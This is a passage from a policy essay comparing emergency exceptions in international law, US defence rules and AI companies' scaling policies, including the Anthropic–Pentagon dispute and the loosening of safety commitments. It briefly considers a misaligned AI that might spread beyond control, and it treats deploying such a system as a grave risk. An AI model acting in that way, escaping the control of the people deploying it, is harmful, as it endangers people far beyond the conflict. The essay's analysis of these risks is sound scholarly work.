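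Courts have therefore ruled on the merits of both designations, and the government needs only one of them. A permanent injunction blocks the designation that Judge Lin struck down, while National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to treat the other as binding. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no question important enough for the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably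 take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

### Elected governments and suppliers who refuse

Accountability is a strong argument for letting the elected government decide. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. If Congress has allowed a use of AI, a company that forbids it is replacing the legislature's judgment with its own, and people who admire this company's red lines might hate the next company's. An army also has to know before a battle that its equipment will work, and it can't plan if a supplier may later object to more uses.

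On the other side, nobody normally has to sell a product for a purpose she thinks is wrong. Unlike a command, a refusal leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, as Hegseth said it could. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The supplier's view is also stronger when the government itself may be the danger. One of Anthropic's two limits protected Americans from surveillance by their own state, and a rule that the state alone decides what is lawful does little to protect them if the law is out of date.

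These positions conflict less than the rhetoric of February did. Judge Lin, who found for Anthropic, said that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it replace Claude. The disagreement is over what a government may do to a supplier that refuses. Excluding its product from weapons systems is close to an ordinary buyer's choice, which is how the Washington majority saw the designation. Compelling the company to supply the product, as Hegseth suggested he might, goes much further. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger the troops. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three that June. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the framers of the constitution had suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

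A's AI might also come from a company whose managers refuse to give the system the authority that the cabinet wants. A could not buy another system within three weeks, so the refusal would work as a veto, and A's people might die because of it. The elected government's claim to decide is strongest in this case. But the refusal would also be evidence of danger, because a company that turns down its largest customer acts against its financial interest. Its warning therefore deserves more trust than a sales pitch, though it isn't conclusive. A company may refuse for the sake of its reputation, and Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for publicity.

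If A's cabinet wanted to overrule the company, it should first have to convince at least a court or an opposition-led committee that had heard the engineers in private. The order should be in writing and carry the ministers' names, so that the engineers would not answer for a decision they had opposed.

The company could not claim the same power in reverse. Suppose its managers believed that A was doomed and the cabinet too timid, and released the AI against B on their own initiative. Although they would know more about the system than anyone else in the country, they would have no authority from A's voters, let alone D's, and if they were wrong, the most they could lose as punishment would be their company and their freedom.

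## Emergency exceptions in law and in AI policy

Country A's cabinet, or the company that built its AI, would make the decision under rules written in calmer times, some of which include an exception for emergencies. A usable exception needs a trigger, someone to decide whether the facts meet it, limits on what it permits, and a duty to explain. Lawyers, defence officials and AI companies have all written emergency exceptions, but few of these have all four parts.

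### Nuclear weapons and the survival of a state

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice (1996) gave a non-binding advisory opinion. All fourteen judges agreed that nuclear weapons are subject to the law of armed conflict. Seven held that using them would generally break that law, but said they could not determine whether it would be illegal in an extreme case of self-defence, when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". The other seven voted against this passage, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried it.

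The trigger is close to Walzer's, but the Court said only that it could not tell whether there was an exemption. The judges disagreed about what followed. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) summarizes their reasons, which show that the tied vote did not divide supporters of an exception from opponents. Bedjaoui voted for the passage but denied that it left open the possibility of lawful use, and he thought it rash to put a state's survival above humanity's. Judge Carl-August Fleischhauer also voted for it, but he thought a state facing destruction could lawfully use the weapons as a last resort if its response was proportionate. Judge Gilbert Guillaume thought much the same but voted against it. He thought that if the law gives no answer, states may act as they think fit.

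Judges Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma voted against the passage because they thought any use of the weapons would be unlawful. Vice-President Stephen Schwebel, who thought their use could be lawful in extraordinary circumstances, complained that after months of agonising the Court had decided that the law did not settle the question.

Koroma's strongest objection was that the passage lets the states most likely to use such weapons decide for themselves whether they may. A government that claims self-defence must report it to the Security Council at once, but it could already have launched its missiles. The limits are also unclear. The Court held that the law of neutrality applies whatever the weapon, and some states had argued that this rules out any weapon whose effects cannot be contained within the warring countries. The Court did not decide whether those states were right.

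Britain had a better answer to that argument than A would have. It told the Court that a small nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas might kill few civilians. The judges replied that no state defending such limited uses had specified the circumstances that would justify them, or shown that they would not lead to all-out nuclear war. Still, physicists understood the immediate effects of the use Britain described. The nearest equivalent for A is the cautious plan of keeping the AI on isolated machines, which A has rejected as too slow.

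Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen thought the real question was whether a state's need to defend itself could be reconciled with the need not to endanger the human species and, if not, which should give way. Weeramantry answered that no credible legal system could contain a rule permitting an act that might destroy the civilisation it belongs to. His argument seems too strong when applied to every nuclear weapon, since one bomb dropped on a fleet would not end civilisation. It is a better argument against releasing an AI that could spread anywhere.

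### The plea of necessity in Article 25

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001. The General Assembly only took note of them, but lawyers generally treat them as customary law, according to an introduction to the text by the International Law Commission (2001). Article 25 covers the plea of necessity, in which a state admits that it acted against an obligation but argues that an emergency kept the act from being wrongful.

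The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allow a state to plead necessity for breaching an international obligation only if the breach was "the only way" to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation was owed, or of the international community as a whole. The plea also fails if the obligation rules it out or if the state contributed to the emergency.

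The Commission prefers fairly modest examples, such as the *Torrey Canyon*. In March 1967 the Liberian-registered oil tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other measures failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the beaches. The ship was already lost, so the bombing did very little harm to its owners or to Liberia.

Like Walzer's doctrine, Article 25 requires a grave, imminent danger and no alternative, but it is much stricter about harming outsiders. Walzer would let a real emergency override a neutral country's rights, whereas under Article 25 no gain to the threatened state can justify serious harm to a neutral's essential interests. If Britain had pleaded necessity for mining Norwegian waters in 1940, it would have lost on this point, and also because it still had many other ways to fight.

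Courts have applied the rule that a state cannot plead necessity if it helped to cause the peril. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on dams it had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build on the Danube, arguing that they would ruin water supplies and wildlife. The International Court of Justice rejected its plea of necessity in 1997. The judges thought that the dangers were too uncertain, that Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and that it had helped to bring the situation about. They also said that a state pleading necessity is not the only judge of whether it meets the conditions.

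In the 1997 judgment, the judges accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if its arrival was certain and inevitable. A government that feared a rival's AI in eighteen months could cite this, but it would have to prove that the disaster was certain, which nobody can do from a forecast of AI progress.

Outside judges do not always agree, though. After Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, foreign investors sued the government over its emergency measures. One tribunal rejected the plea of necessity in 2005, partly because Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. In 2006 another accepted the plea for nearly seventeen months of the crisis. Both rulings came too late to affect what the government did.

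The ICRC's *Necessity defence* explains that states cannot plead necessity to excuse breaches of the law of armed conflict, except where a treaty explicitly allows it, because that law is already meant for emergencies. So A could not use Article 25 to excuse an indiscriminate attack, but it could try to use it if its AI broke into computers in C, the neighbour that fears B, or in D, the country across the ocean. The law review article *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* warns that the plea is especially open to abuse because states can invoke it against countries that did nothing to cause the emergency, such as D.

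A clearly faces a grave and imminent peril. It would fail the "only way" test if its older AI or a willing ally could stop B. If it passed, it would still have to show that it was not seriously harming D's essential interests, and A's lawyers would say that a small risk of harm is not harm. Article 25 does not mention risk, so their argument could work. A tribunal two years later might condemn A if the AI had spread and acquit it if the AI had not, even though A's ministers knew the same things in both cases. The verdict would then depend on luck, as Walzer objected. A fairer tribunal would ask what a reasonable government would have concluded from the test reports.

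The contribution bar would also count against A if it had no alternatives because it had chosen to depend on an AI it distrusted for its defence. The Commission's commentary requires a substantial contribution, so an ordinary failure to buy enough air defences probably wouldn't count. A government that had raced against B and so helped to start the war would have a much weaker case.

Whatever the tribunal decided, A would have to resume meeting its obligations as soon as the peril had passed, and Article 27 leaves open whether it would owe compensation for the damage. The articles impose no general duty to publish reasons, but a state relying on the plea has to justify itself to whoever complains.

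### The Pentagon's waiver for urgent need

The US military's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, as updated in January 2023, requires senior officials to review some of these weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. Among other things, the officials check that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

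The threshold is far below a supreme emergency, because a local commander's shortage could count as an urgent need. An official of the department that wants the weapon decides whether it is met. The department does not have to explain a waiver to the public, but Congress has since required it to list any waivers in regular reports to the congressional defence committees.

The waiver is reasonable for many weapons. If enemy drones are killing soldiers every day and a new automatic gun can shoot them down, waiting three months for a committee could lead to more deaths than a faulty gun would. The harm from a fault would be local, and the soldiers could switch the gun off. The waiver makes much less sense for a system that might get out of control, because it removes the review that would reveal the danger and keeps the legal review.

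A plan like A's would not even need the waiver in the United States. The 2023 directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so an AI meant to shut down an enemy's command network would fall outside it.

### The defence AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, during the dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War. He wrote that the department must accept that the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh those of imperfect alignment, and he told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He did not define alignment and may have meant only agreement among the department's offices, but most readers of a document about AI will think of misaligned systems.

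A defence official could give good reasons for impatience. Armies often buy software so slowly that it is out of date when it arrives, and soldiers suffer as a result. If an AI sorts maintenance records with occasional mistakes, a year's delay probably does more harm than the mistakes. But Hegseth's sentence also applies to an AI with authority over communications or weapons, whose mistakes could easily do more harm than a delay. He gave one answer for both cases without estimating either risk.

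As an emergency exception, Hegseth's rule would fail nearly every condition of Walzer's doctrine. The danger he had in mind was falling behind in a race, which is neither imminent nor the destruction of a people. The permission has no obvious end, because the race has none. The rule also reverses the burden of proof. Walzer's doctrine requires a leader to show that the danger is extreme before she takes the forbidden risk, whereas Hegseth's rule would require an official who wanted to delay a system to argue against a presumption that delay is worse. The strategy told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, the demand that Anthropic refused.

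Hegseth was setting a policy on ordinary risks. He did not claim to set aside any moral prohibition, and the law of war still applied to whatever his department bought. But a department that reasons in peacetime as if it were at war has little room left to become less cautious in a real emergency.

### Anthropic's emergency clause of 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The company promised to pause scaling its models (making them more capable) whenever it could not meet the safety measures it had set for models that powerful. The rules for amending the policy included a clause on "a situation of extreme emergency". If, for example, a clearly bad actor, "such as a rogue state", was scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, and AI would help with the defence,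 Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions.

This is the closest any of these texts comes to Walzer. The danger had to be both extreme and imminent. Anthropic said it would act only in consultation with governmental authorities and would present its case publicly "to the extent possible", which meets much of what Orend's rules on outside help and publicity require. Anthropic's board also had to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company.

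The clause lacked a date for restoring the restrictions and did not require Anthropic to try other measures first. The people who would make the decision worked for a company that might profit from it, and consulting a government is a weak check if that government is the one asking for looser limits. Anthropic also did not say that its own model must not cause a worse catastrophe than the rogue state's. But a footnote elsewhere in the policy contained a good principle, that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own models to pose one.

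The clause soon became broader, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research centre GovAI. In the second version, in effect from October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It promised in that case to invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. The exception no longer required a bad actor or imminent destruction. This moved the company's policy from something like a supreme emergency towards something like the sliding scale.

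### What replaced it in 2026

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed in February 2026. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it accompanies a dramatic acceleration in AI progress that seems likely to result from automated research.

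Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, unless it loses its lead first. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival has adopted, if it can do so at a similar cost, but not necessarily to delay for it.

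The 2026 promise does not cover the case where a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which the 2024 clause treated as an exception. In that case Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. Anthropic also admits that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation covered by the promise applies. In 2023 a company in such doubt would have had to keep its promise to pause, but the 2026 promise to delay applies only once the company has clear or strong evidence about other companies' secret work.

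Anthropic judges all this for itself, and its board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust. The duty to explain is fairly strong, because Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every few months that give its reasons for going ahead. Outside experts must review a published report if it covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reader would need to assess the danger. The Trust can also ask for a review, and since April 2026 it has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

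### The case for the change

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. The total risk depends on every developer, so if only the careful ones pause, the careless ones set the pace. Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would alert governments, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high. Some of the security it would need against the best-equipped spies was "currently not possible", according to a report by the research organisation RAND.

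Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that declaring a model to have crossed certain thresholds would have forced a damaging pause, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result, but the problem applies to emergency rules in general. Leaders will tend to exaggerate a danger if an emergency gives them powers, and to play it down if admitting it loses them money or freedom. Having someone else make the judgment would deal with both problems, whereas softening the consequences of admitting a danger deals only with the second. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations do this kind of review yet.

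Karnofsky also defends the change against people who would have preferred Anthropic to keep its old promise and invoke the exception when it had to. He helped METR, a research group that tests AI models, develop the idea of such policies in 2023. METR suggested that a company could keep scaling if its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and the company had exhausted other ways to stop them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

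Karnofsky now thinks this overestimated how clear the evidence would be. He expects that if a company invoked such a clause today, nobody would be alarmed and other developers would learn that they could drop promises that became inconvenient. He may be right about the reaction, but METR's version required a company to admit that it was doing something dangerous which its own rules forbade, much as Walzer asks a leader to admit guilt. A company that has removed the rule doesn't have to admit to breaking it.

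Williams and Freund were hostile to the rewrite at first but became more favourable. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that the public can't use. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn far more attention than publishing a worrying report. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies, and Williams and Freund fear that some will weaken theirs without adding anything. They argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation.

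This last criticism is the most damaging because it follows from the company's own argument. If only collective action can keep people safe, a company that goes ahead alone has a strong duty to bring collective action about. Anthropic promises to work for it, but the promise is hard to measure. A company may also rewrite its own voluntary policy, but doing so does not weaken the claim to safety of the people it endangers, who never agreed to that policy.

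### Rivals with weaker safeguards at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a narrower exception than Anthropic's 2024 policy. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

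The duty to announce the change and the limit on overall risk are both valuable. But the company is again the judge, and the exception can spread. If one developer released a model with very poor safeguards, every other company could lower its own safeguards to a little above that level. Each could truthfully say that it had added almost nothing to the danger, even though together they might add a good deal.

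Whether a rival's carelessness excuses one's own depends on the kind of danger. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second equally careless model may not help him much more. But each misaligned AI adds its own chance of going wrong, so a rival's carelessness does not make one's own less dangerous. Leaders could not excuse the risk of using an AI they distrusted by pointing out that a rival was doing the same.

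Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025 version) is vaguer. The company recommends some safeguards for the whole industry because they would do little good unless all the relevant developers adopted them. It adds that its own adoption of the framework's procedures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. That statement openly acknowledges competition, but readers can rely on very little in it because it includes no test of danger and no requirement to announce a decision to hold back.

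All three companies were responding to rivals, and rivals with weak safeguards are much more common than supreme emergencies. It is still fair to hold the companies to a doctrine about the destruction of peoples, because all three have warned that their technology could cause catastrophes, and taking that kind of risk needs an equally serious justification. A company that said it was accepting a small chance of disaster to keep its market share would persuade nobody, so it has to claim that the world would be worse off if it fell behind, and someone outside the company should check that claim.

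The table compares each text with Walzer's conditions and with Orend's rules for a country already in an emergency. It leaves out Orend's rule on right intention because none of the texts includes a test of motives.

| Text | Grave and imminent danger | Last resort | No worse disaster for others | Ends with the danger | Likely to work | Announced, with outside help or advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
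| International Court of Justice, 1996 | Yes, a state's survival | Yes, through the ordinary rules of self-defence | Undecided | Yes, through the same rules | Not stated | Report to the Security Council |
| Article 25 | Yes | Yes, "the only way" | Yes, the strictest test here | Yes | Implied | No general duty |
| Directive 3000.09 waiver | No, urgent military need is enough | No | Only through the legal review | Not stated | No | Reports to Congress |
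| Hegseth's strategy, 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes, imminent global catastrophe | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly, since AI must help with the defence | Yes, as far as possible, after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No, a close rival is enough | No | No firm limit | No, the duty to delay ends when the lead does | No | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases |
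| OpenAI, April 2025 | No, a rival's weaker safeguards are enough | No | Partly, no meaningful rise in overall risk | Not stated | No | Public acknowledgement |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No, other developers' inaction may be enough | No | No | Not stated | No | Not stated |
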